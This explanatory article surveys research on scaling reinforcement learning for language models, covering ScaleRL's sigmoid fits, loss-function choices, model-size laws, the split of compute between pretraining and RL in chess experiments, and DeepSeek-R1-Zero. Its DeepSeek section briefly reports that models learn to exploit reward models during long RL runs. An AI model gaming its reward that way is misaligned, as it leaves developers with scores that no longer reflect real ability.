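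Far beyond the midpoint, the formula becomes $A - D/C^{B}$, where $D$ is a constant. The remaining gap then shrinks as a power of compute, as it does in pretraining, but the exponents are very different. The longest run in the study had a fitted exponent of 1.70, so each tenfold increase in compute removes 98% of the remaining gap, compared with about a third in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The comparison is uneven because the Chinchilla figure assumes that the model and the text both grow with compute. Khatri and colleagues held the model and the set of problems fixed, so their result shows how quickly one model approaches its limit on one set of problems.

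An ordinary power law proved unreliable when fitted to the whole curve. Fitted to the longest run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points, and the measured scores levelled off near 0.65. The ScaleRL fits normally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the data in most runs, because scores climb fast and irregularly there and some recipes stall for a while.

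### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a basic recipe close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. One of the largest effects came from reducing rounding error. Some GPUs generate the rollouts and others update the model, and the two groups run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so it is sensitive to small errors. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups of GPUs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

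The loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also mattered. DAPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase passes a limit. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps each token's weight but keeps learning from every token. GSPO compares the probabilities of whole rollouts instead of single tokens. CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling also changed with its limit, rising to a best value and then falling, so a developer who chose a bad limit could mistake the resulting ceiling for the most RL can achieve. CISPO gave nearly the same result with limits of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO sometimes collapsed partway through a run, and on a larger model, restarting from an earlier point did not fix this.

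Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. PipelineRL, for example, reduces GPU idle time by sending each new version of the model to the GPUs generating rollouts before those rollouts are finished. Three ways of normalising the advantages performed about equally well.

The combined recipe, ScaleRL, uses CISPO, PipelineRL and the 32-bit fix. It also leaves out problems that currently give no signal and permanently drops any problem the model gets right at least 90% of the time. Khatri and colleagues then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly every variant ended within 0.02 of the same ceiling, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeats of one run. Going back to DAPO lowered the exponent from 2.01 to 1.77 but did not change the ceiling. Even removing the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model,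 though it hurt a larger one.

The nine-point gain from better rounding was therefore measured on a weaker recipe, and the gains from separate improvements can't simply be summed, probably because several of them fix the same instability. A fitted ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model and the problems, so a low one may only mean that the method has a flaw.

Once the recipe was sound, bigger changes still raised the ceiling. These are the fitted values:

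| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 768 rollouts per step | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 512 rollouts per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

More rollouts per step and longer rollouts each raise the ceiling by 3.5 points, but each also more than quadruples the compute needed to reach the midpoint. A short comparison can therefore favor the run with the lower ceiling. If both runs start at 0.30, the fitted curves put the standard run at 0.60 after 16,000 GPU-hours and the run with 2,048 rollouts per step at 0.53. The curves don't cross until about 38,000 GPU-hours.

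Starting from a stronger model raised the ceiling more than any change to the RL method in the table. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token and chooses among 16 groups of specialised parameters, passed the smaller model's performance with one sixth of the RL compute. That figure excludes pretraining, where Meta used far more compute for Scout, so it doesn't show that the larger model needed less compute overall.

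### From 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with 2,048 rollouts per step. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, extended it to 100,000, and kept training. The new scores followed the extended curve closely. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores from training up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

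These are real forecasts, but they are less demanding than the number of GPU-hours suggests. The fitted values imply that the longest run had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000. If it started at 0.30, the second half of the run added about 1.6 points, which is less than the two-point margin of error on the ceiling. The Scout test is somewhat harder, since it covers nearly a threefold increase in compute and the stretch from 90% to 98% of the gain. The forecasts show that the method can be used to tell when a run is close to its ceiling. This is very useful to someone deciding whether to pay for another 50,000 hours, particularly when the power law fitted to the same scores put the ceiling at a perfect score. The tests provide little evidence that the method can forecast a ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

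They also depend on the run staying stable. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's version of GRPO broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. In the standard set-up, training usually became unstable when the limit cut off 10% to 15% of rollouts. A sigmoid fitted before that point does not predict the instability.

According to Interconnects, developers use pretraining scaling laws to choose the model size and amount of text for a large run that they cannot try out first, whereas the RL fits mostly help them decide which algorithm to keep running. The sigmoid has no term for model size or the supply of problems, so a stronger base model or a new dataset needs a new curve. Interconnects also doubts that Polaris-53K is hard enough to support strong conclusions, because its team found that 8-billion-parameter models can solve most problems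 of this kind after simple SFT on reasoning traces.

The validation problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so the validation curve can stay predictable even after scores on other tests stop improving. ScaleRL's scores on the 2024 AIME also rose steadily, but in runs with smaller batches, scores on outside tests levelled off while the validation score kept rising.

When programming problems were added to the training set, mathematics and code followed separate curves, with exponents of 2.05 and 1.09. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain would therefore take about 9 times as much compute in mathematics and 56 times as much in code. The ceilings were close, at 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code, but the same compute budget could bring one subject near its ceiling while the other still had much to gain.

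### How an S-curve can look straight

The middle of an S-curve can look like a straight line. The invented run with a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours would score 0.328 after 400 hours, then gain the same 0.127 from each of the next two tenfold increases, to 4,000 and 40,000 hours. The tenfold increase after that would add only 0.025.

The algebra explains why this happens. Close to the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

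$$R_C \approx \frac{R_0 + A}{2} + \frac{(A - R_0)\,B}{4}\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}$$

which is a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Its slope depends on the total gain multiplied by the exponent. A run with twice the total gain and half the exponent has the same slope, so measurements from the straight part cannot tell a developer which of the two is under way. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use this approximation in a joint law for pretraining and RL, because most of their runs stop too early to reveal a ceiling. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to the same runs, the two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range, and they found extrapolation reliable only to about twice the compute.

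Meta published straight lines for Muse Spark's RL scaling in April 2026, though six months earlier researchers at the same company had fitted curves that bend. Muse Spark was probably still on the middle part of its S-curve, with a stronger base model and presumably far more problems to learn from. Meta gives no formula or ceiling, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much of the straight part remains. It was much more exact about pretraining. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new pretraining recipe matches Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute, but it gives no such figure for RL.

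OpenAI's line is harder to reconcile with ScaleRL. From o1 to o3, the AIME score rose from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. A sigmoid between 0% and 100% that matches this rise has an exponent of about 0.33, compared with 1.65 to 1.92 for the runs in the table. With an exponent of 1.9, nearly all of the rise would have happened within a single tenfold increase.

So OpenAI's chart cannot just show a larger ScaleRL run. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI kept adding harder problems, longer rollouts and better methods as it spent more. The line would then cut across a series of S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. OpenAI has not published enough to check this. If this explanation is right, the shallow slope that Ord measured partly reflects how fast one company could improve its training set-up, and is a weaker measure of the return from running a fixed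 set-up for longer.

The bend also depends on what the researchers measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and rated them by comparing their results on the same levels. They used a variant of Elo, the chess rating system, which has no maximum, unlike a pass rate. The ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and could be forecast across a hundredfold increase in compute, but the average game score did not extrapolate well.

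### Model size in the scaling law

Khatri and colleagues tried only two models. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, made model size their main variable. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure is the error rate $L$ on 500 held-out problems, and they found that it falls as a power of compute:

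$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $E(N)$ is a constant for each size. The exponent $k$ measures how fast a model learns. It grows with model size but never exceeds $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half of that limit when the model has $N_0$ parameters. For the Qwen2.5 base models, the fitted limit is 0.135 and $N_0$ is 13.1 billion. Those two numbers give the following rates:

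| Parameters | Exponent k | Errors removed by ten times more RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Limit for very large models | 0.135 | 27% |

A model thus has to reach a certain size before it gains much from more RL compute, and beyond about 32 billion parameters, extra size speeds up learning only a little. At small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because each step uses less compute and it can train for more steps. When fitted only to the six smaller sizes, the law predicts an exponent of about 0.122 for the largest model, close to the 0.114 obtained when that model's results are included.

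The returns are still modest. Each tenfold increase in RL compute cuts the largest model's errors by 23%, so halving them would take more than 400 times as much compute. The power law also has no ceiling, so under it every model would eventually solve every problem. Tan and colleagues could not have seen a ceiling near 100%, since even their largest model failed about two in five of the held-out problems. In an appendix, they fit an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, and treat the power law as a summary of its steepest part. Their results therefore conflict with ScaleRL much less than the two formulas do.

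They repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models and found the same form of law, but with a limit of 0.089, compared with 0.128 for the comparable Qwen models. They conclude that the optimisation process, not the model's architecture, governs how RL scales. This may be true of the curve's shape. But by the fitted values, a Llama model above roughly 2.4 billion parameters gains less from each tenfold increase than a Qwen model of the same size, so the slope also depends on which model the training starts from.

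One of their experiments held the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set of problems more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 caused overfitting. If ScaleRL's longest run kept to 16 attempts per problem, its 7,400 steps amount to about 18 passes through the training set. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the run levelled off, although the two studies used different models and methods.

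### Dividing a fixed RL budget

All these curves treat RL compute as one quantity, but a developer also has to decide what to buy with it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on this question. They measure the budget in rollouts:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ is the number of rollouts per problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. With a budget of a million rollouts and 32 problems per batch, a developer can run 8 rollouts per problem and update the model about 3,900 times, or run 512 rollouts per problem and update it 61 times.

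The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, up to a limit. More attempts made the score climb more slowly but level off later and at a higher value, much as larger batches did in ScaleRL. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number reached 512 at the largest budgets, and using as many as 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit. With a training set of 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

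The best number of rollouts per problem was lower for hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, than for easier ones. Many of the hard problems stayed unsolved however often the model tried them, so extra rollouts mostly produced more failures, and the compute was more useful for additional updates on problems where the model had begun to succeed. Training the model to solve a hard problem at least once in four attempts worked best with more rollouts per problem than training it to succeed on all four.

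Cheng, Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit of many attempts per problem to reduced interference, which occurs when an update that helps with one problem harms another. Even in the easier set, the model ended training with a success rate near zero on some problems it had originally solved 30% to 60% of the time. More attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they kept the total batch fixed and tried only 8 to 32 attempts, a range too narrow to show the effect.

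Scoring can also use part of the compute budget. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided compute among sampling rollouts, updating the model and scoring. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models, with two short rollouts per problem. With simple rules for scoring, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the highest rewards in runs that spent about 72% of their compute on updates. With a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of a solution, the best share was about 44%. Much of that drop occurred because the grader had 7 billion parameters and used a good part of the budget, which reduced the share left for updates.

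The results do not show that the expensive grader was worth using. On two outside sets of mathematics problems, 500 problems in all, the best accuracy under each of five scoring methods ranged from 69.8% to 71.4%. That is a difference of eight answers, which could easily be due to chance.

The 72% share counts operations, whereas ScaleRL's split counts GPUs, with a typical run using 64 to generate rollouts and only 16 to update the model. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so training that uses each token once spends three quarters of its operations on updates. But a model generates tokens one after another, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, while an update processes a whole rollout at once. Pretraining also processes whole passages at once, so comparing RL with pretraining by operations alone understates the GPU time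 RL needs.

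## Chess models and the split of compute between the two stages

A developer who trains a model from scratch has to divide compute between pretraining and RL. Companies have moved a lot of compute to RL since 2024, mostly without publishing evidence that the new split is good. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues directly studied how to divide compute between the two stages, using small models that play chess.

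### What developers have spent

Khatri and colleagues put the RL run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. In May 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% as many operations as pretraining, assuming about 2 trillion tokens of rollouts. That estimate looks much too high. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, whose average length rose to about 9,000 tokens, come to tens of billions of tokens. By Epoch AI's method, that would be well under 1% of the operations in pretraining. R1 had its own RL run, but that can't explain such a large gap.

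The split between RL and pretraining depends on whether compute is measured in operations or GPU time, because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour during RL. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's capacity and pretraining 15–35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL takes twice as much GPU time as pretraining for the same number of operations.

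A model can reason well even when RL makes up a small share of its training compute. Epoch AI calculated that RL compute was less than 1% of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, yet both models did well on benchmarks. Both companies had first used SFT to train their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so much of the compute-intensive exploration had already happened when those other models were trained.

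xAI went much further with Grok 4 in July 2025. It used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) called the resulting parity with pretraining a first for the industry. If the two models had equally large pretraining runs, RL for Grok 3 had come to about a tenth of pretraining.

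The highest published shares of compute spent on training beyond the base model come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In February 2026, the digital agency Digital Applied reported that Cursor had scaled up RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5 and had used more compute for post-training than went into pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic in which about 85% of total compute went to Cursor's additional training and RL. That is more than five times the compute used for the base model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

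| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | RL, in operations |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | RL, in operations |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL, in GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | RL, unit not stated |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | RL and Cursor's other training |

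In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would soon reach the limit set by total training compute. OpenAI had increased its RL compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI guessed that RL was less than a thousandfold behind. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow.

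RL compute quickly caught up with pretraining compute. xAI announced parity two months after the forecast, and the SemiAnalysis estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic put everything after pretraining at 55% of their compute by the end of 2026. The shift came partly from smaller pretraining runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

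The predicted slowdown is harder to check, because no company has published how fast its RL compute grew in 2026. But a slowdown is hard to avoid, because a stage that already takes 55% of the compute cannot double its share. From here, RL compute has to grow at about the same rate as total compute, which is the point of Ord's calculation.

### Training a chess model in three stages

These figures show what companies chose, but a company rarely trains the same model with several different splits to test its choice. Shen and colleagues could make this comparison with chess because the models are small, human games are plentiful, and a program can check every move.

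Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens, from a vocabulary of 81, for the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. The full collection held 54 billion tokens. They removed every game that passed through a position in one of their puzzles, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

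SFT then taught the models to reason before moving. The reasoning is a list of possible continuations, with no English, proposed by a pretrained chess model with 200 million parameters. The list is followed by the continuation that a checker, such as the chess engine Stockfish, rated best.

For RL, the models made eight attempts at each puzzle, and GRPO compared the results. Each puzzle had one correct line of play, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, but a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward of 1, so the practical question is how good the pretrained model needs to be before RL begins.

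Shen and colleagues ran RL from 36 pretrained models with 20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters. They measured compute in operations, counting ten per parameter for each RL token. Eight were for generating the token and training on it, and two were for processing it with a frozen copy of the model, which was used to keep the policy from drifting too far.

### The joint law

Shen and colleagues fitted the straight-line approximation of the S-curve to each run. They then looked for ways to predict the height and slope of each line from the pretraining that came before it. The result is

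$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference of 10²⁰ operations. When $C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{ref}}$, the bracket is zero and $R = f(L)$.

$L$ is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model has not seen. With the fitted constants,

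$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

A model with a loss of 0.50 would therefore score 24% after 10²⁰ operations of RL, and one with a loss of 0.45 would score 43%, so a small improvement in predicting human moves goes with a large improvement in solving puzzles.

The function $g(N,T)$ is the slope, the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens $T$ and, more weakly, with the number of parameters $N$. Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In those fits, ten times more pretraining data raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.4 points for ten times more parameters. Extra pretraining data therefore increases the gain from later RL as well as lowering the loss.

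Ranking the models by pretraining loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by their scores after RL. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree perfectly, rises from 0.93 after 10¹⁶ operations of RL to 0.99 after 10²⁰. The slope is harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens is 0.84.

The law also predicted runs that Shen and colleagues had left out of the fit. Given only a model's size and amount of pretraining data, it predicted scores during RL with a typical error of 1.9 points. With the measured pretraining loss, the error fell to 1.0 point. One advantage over ScaleRL is that the joint law needs no RL results from the run it forecasts, whereas Khatri and colleagues needed the first half of a run to forecast the rest.

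### The best split

Shen and colleagues combined the law with a chess-fitted version of the Chinchilla formula to estimate a training plan's score without running it. They searched hundreds of ways to divide each budget. At the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, RL should receive about 20% of the compute. RL's best share rises to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model becomes the best choice. The amount of pretraining data stays close to what the Chinchilla formula gives.

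In the runs themselves, RL's share of compute in the best runs of the 20-million-parameter model also rose, from 5% to 32%, as total compute increased. With a small budget, starting RL earlier never made up for a weaker pretrained model. The exact percentages matter less than the upward trend, because many splits come within half a point of the best score.

Part of the upward trend comes from the shape of the formula. Pretraining loss has a floor, so further pretraining eventually raises $f$ by less and less. The RL term has no such limit, and every tenfold increase in RL adds the same number of points.

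Even 28% is far below the RL share of Grok 4 or the Composer models, but that doesn't mean those companies spend too much on RL. The chess calculation assumes a developer starting from nothing. A company with a good base model has already paid for pretraining, and can choose between adding more RL to that model and starting a new one. Cursor had an even easier choice, since Moonshot AI had paid to pretrain Kimi K2.5 and published the model.

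The best split of compute also depends on the measure. RL raised pass@1 in every set of runs, but for models larger than 20 million parameters, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 further than RL did. A developer who can make many attempts at a problem and check them all should therefore put a larger share of compute into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

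### What happens to individual moves

Shen and colleagues could see why pass@16 barely changed, because in chess they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the correct move more likely when it was already in the model's top three. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, which makes the correct move less likely to appear even in 16 attempts.

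If RL only made a model more confident in its existing preferences, raising all the old probabilities to the same power would reproduce the new ones. Shen and colleagues tested this on a 50-million-parameter model. The best single power, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the change after 750 steps of RL. Some of the moves that RL made more likely had almost no probability before, which is relevant to the dispute over whether RL creates new ability.

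After RL, the models considered more and better alternatives in their written reasoning, but they did not look further ahead and still rarely found the correct continuation when it was several moves deep. More RL of the same kind may therefore do little for the hardest puzzles, which these models seldom solve.

### From chess to text

To see whether the pattern holds for ordinary language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They then gave 14 versions of it, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, the same SFT followed by RL on mathematics problems. Lower pretraining loss again went with higher scores after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This supports both parts of the law, but all 14 versions have the same number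 of parameters and come from one pretraining run, so the experiment cannot show how model size affects the slope. Shen and colleagues also did not look for the best split of compute in this experiment.

Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* similarly found, at a far larger scale, that lowering the pretraining loss improved performance after RL. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for any one token, and continued its pretraining with more code before RL.

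Other experiments suggest that this depends on pretraining with the right kind of text. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters, pretraining them on general educational web pages, continuing with mathematical text, and finishing with SFT and RL on mathematics problems. After all these stages, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 18.0% of the test problems if its general pretraining had covered 80 billion tokens, 17.5% with 160 billion and 20.1% with 320 billion, so quadrupling the general pretraining added about two percentage points.

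The mathematical text made a much larger difference. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 6% on a set of school problems without it, and 21% with 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text. The gain from RL also grew with the amount of mathematical text, and without any, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone. For a general model, a fall in average loss may come from text unrelated to the tasks used in RL. Chess avoids this difficulty because the games and the puzzles concern the same subject.

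Qi and colleagues also found diminishing returns from RL. Accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 16 passes through 100,000 problems. Pass@16 began to fall after four passes, as the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. With the same model and a fixed set of 100,000 problems to divide between SFT and RL, they got the best results in mathematics by using at least 70,000 for SFT, and the best results on other kinds of reasoning by using 90,000 for RL.

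### Why the law stops short of the largest models

Shen and colleagues searched for the best split only up to 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ operations in 2025, at least 100,000 times as many. A straight-line trend in scores extended that far would eventually exceed 100%.

There are signs of problems much closer to the data. When Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of the 680-million-parameter model and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error rose to 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other three sizes. The 680-million-parameter model is only 3.4 times as large as the 200-million-parameter one. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models came close to a perfect score and their slopes fell, so the link between pretraining data and slope no longer held on those puzzles.

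The constants are probably also specific to chess. Training on ten times as many chess games removes about 79% of the loss that comes from limited data, compared with about 48% for text, using the exponent published by Hoffmann and colleagues. Chess models also don't need to know facts about the world, and their rollouts are at most about 3,000 tokens long. A leading company's rollouts can be far longer, which would increase the compute needed for RL relative to pretraining and change the best split between the two.

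### An analytical model with a different answer

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, calculated instead that the best RL share first rises with total compute and then falls. They replaced the language model with single-layer networks, which are simple enough that equations can describe all of their training.

Pretraining in this model finds the most important directions in a set of unlabelled data. More pretraining data makes those directions more accurate, but the later stages cannot change them. In SFT and RL, a small network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, although some of the corrections are wrong. RL gives a reward only if every decision is right.

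The strict reward makes RL slow to start. With six decisions, a network that gets each one right 60% of the time is rewarded in about 5% of its attempts. At 90% accuracy, it is rewarded in 53%. SFT before RL raises the accuracy and so shortens the slow start. Patel and colleagues confirmed the slow start in a 1-billion-parameter language model, whose rewards stayed near zero at first when they began RL without SFT.

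Patel and colleagues do not explain why their result differs from the chess result, but the set-ups suggest a reason. Shen and colleagues used one fixed SFT recipe, so any extra compute had to go to pretraining or RL. Patel and colleagues split one budget among pretraining, SFT and RL. In their model, longer SFT lowers the error that RL eventually reaches, and for a given amount of pretraining, SFT's share of the combined SFT and RL budget rises as that budget grows. This alone can reduce RL's share, an effect the chess experiment could not have detected.

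The two teams also treat the limits of RL differently. In the analytical model, pretraining limits the accuracy RL can reach, and halving the remaining error takes four times as much pretraining data. As RL approaches that limit, extra compute helps more in pretraining. The joint law has no such limit because it describes only the part of each run before the curve flattens.

The best split also depends on the quality of the example answers. Patel and colleagues found the rise and fall when 20% of the corrections in SFT were wrong. With more errors, it was best to give RL a larger share of a fixed budget. They left out the cost of obtaining good examples, and including it would favour RL further in subjects where experts have to write them.

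For small models and budgets, the chess result is the better guide because it comes from real training runs with the same kind of network that language models use. At larger budgets, a limit set by pretraining is more realistic than a trend that continues unchanged, and the chess experiment provides some evidence for such a limit. Ten runs with the 20-million-parameter model lasted long enough to estimate a performance ceiling. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and differences in pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. If larger models behave the same way, a company can add RL to an old base model for a while but will eventually need a better one. This fits OpenAI's history. According to SemiAnalysis, the company relied on post-training and RL for 18 months of progress on one base model, then returned to scaling pretraining.

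## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mathematics and the question of new ability

The chess models all learned from worked reasoning before RL began. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that stage when it trained R1-Zero, so the run is the clearest public example of what RL can do with little more than a base model and an answer key. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that they started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token.

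DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program scored accuracy by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, by running the code against tests. It scored format by checking that the markers were in place. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. DeepSeek did not use a reward model here because it had found that models learn to exploit one during long RL runs. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and GRPO used the scores to update the model. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

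In the version published in *Nature*, the model solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each before RL and 77.9% afterwards, or 86.7% with a majority vote. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retells the project step by step, gives a pass@1 of 71.0% from an earlier version. The model improved most on harder problems. On MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, its score on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. Its score rose from about 78% to 95% on level four, and from about 55% to 90% on level five.

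DeepSeek plots the AIME score against training steps. Rollouts grew longer during training, so the chart doesn't show how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A curve fitted to the earlier scores would not have predicted the jump in accuracy. Khatri and colleagues also found that longer rollouts raise the level at which performance plateaus.

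The longer answers contained more checking. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common over the run, and "wait" was almost absent until about halfway through. DeepSeek had not rewarded double-checking, so it presumably became more common because attempts that included it were more often correct.

However, the base model's pretraining data probably already included examples of this kind of reasoning. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think training on this data enabled the model to generate plausible solutions, which RL could then select from.

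When DeepSeek applied the same method to a weaker base model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the result was much weaker, at 47.0% on AIME. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a model of the same size reached 72.6% through distillation, which here means SFT on answers from a stronger model. Imitation also worked on the larger V3-Base. DeepSeek tidied up a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions and used them for SFT, which took V3-Base's AIME score to 59.0% before any further RL. Copying R1-Zero's way of reasoning thus took much less training than discovering it through RL. The remaining stages of training, which produced R1, made the answers more readable but brought the AIME score only to 79.8%.

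### Why mathematics suits reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues say the key to R1-Zero was hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. Mathematics provides the first two more easily than almost any other subject. The answer to each of the 26,000 mathematics questions in DeepSeek's training data was a number, an expression or an equation. An automatic check of such answers is hard to exploit, but it also rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

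Attempts at mathematics questions also take little time and compute. DeepSeek's questions averaged 122 tokens, and a model can work on one without installing software, running a simulator or waiting for an opponent to move. Rollouts in software engineering take far longer, according to Microsoft AI's figures, so a developer can run many more attempts at each mathematics question in the same time.

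Mathematics also offers problems at every level of difficulty. This matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. DeepSeek's questions ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads. As a model improves, the developer needs harder problems, which mathematics contests have been producing for generations.

The base model also has to succeed sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs to learn something new on the problems it never solves. It proposes a curriculum that uses outside structure to help the model towards solving them. DeepSeek could start without a curriculum because V3-Base already solved about one AIME problem in six.

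### Proof checkers as rewards

Comparing final answers doesn't work for most of higher mathematics, where the task is to prove a statement. DeepSeek excluded proofs from its training data because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. A proof checker removes this difficulty. Many AI projects use Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing their proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model may guess that the answer to a counting problem is 45, but to earn a reward in Lean it has to prove that the answer is correct.

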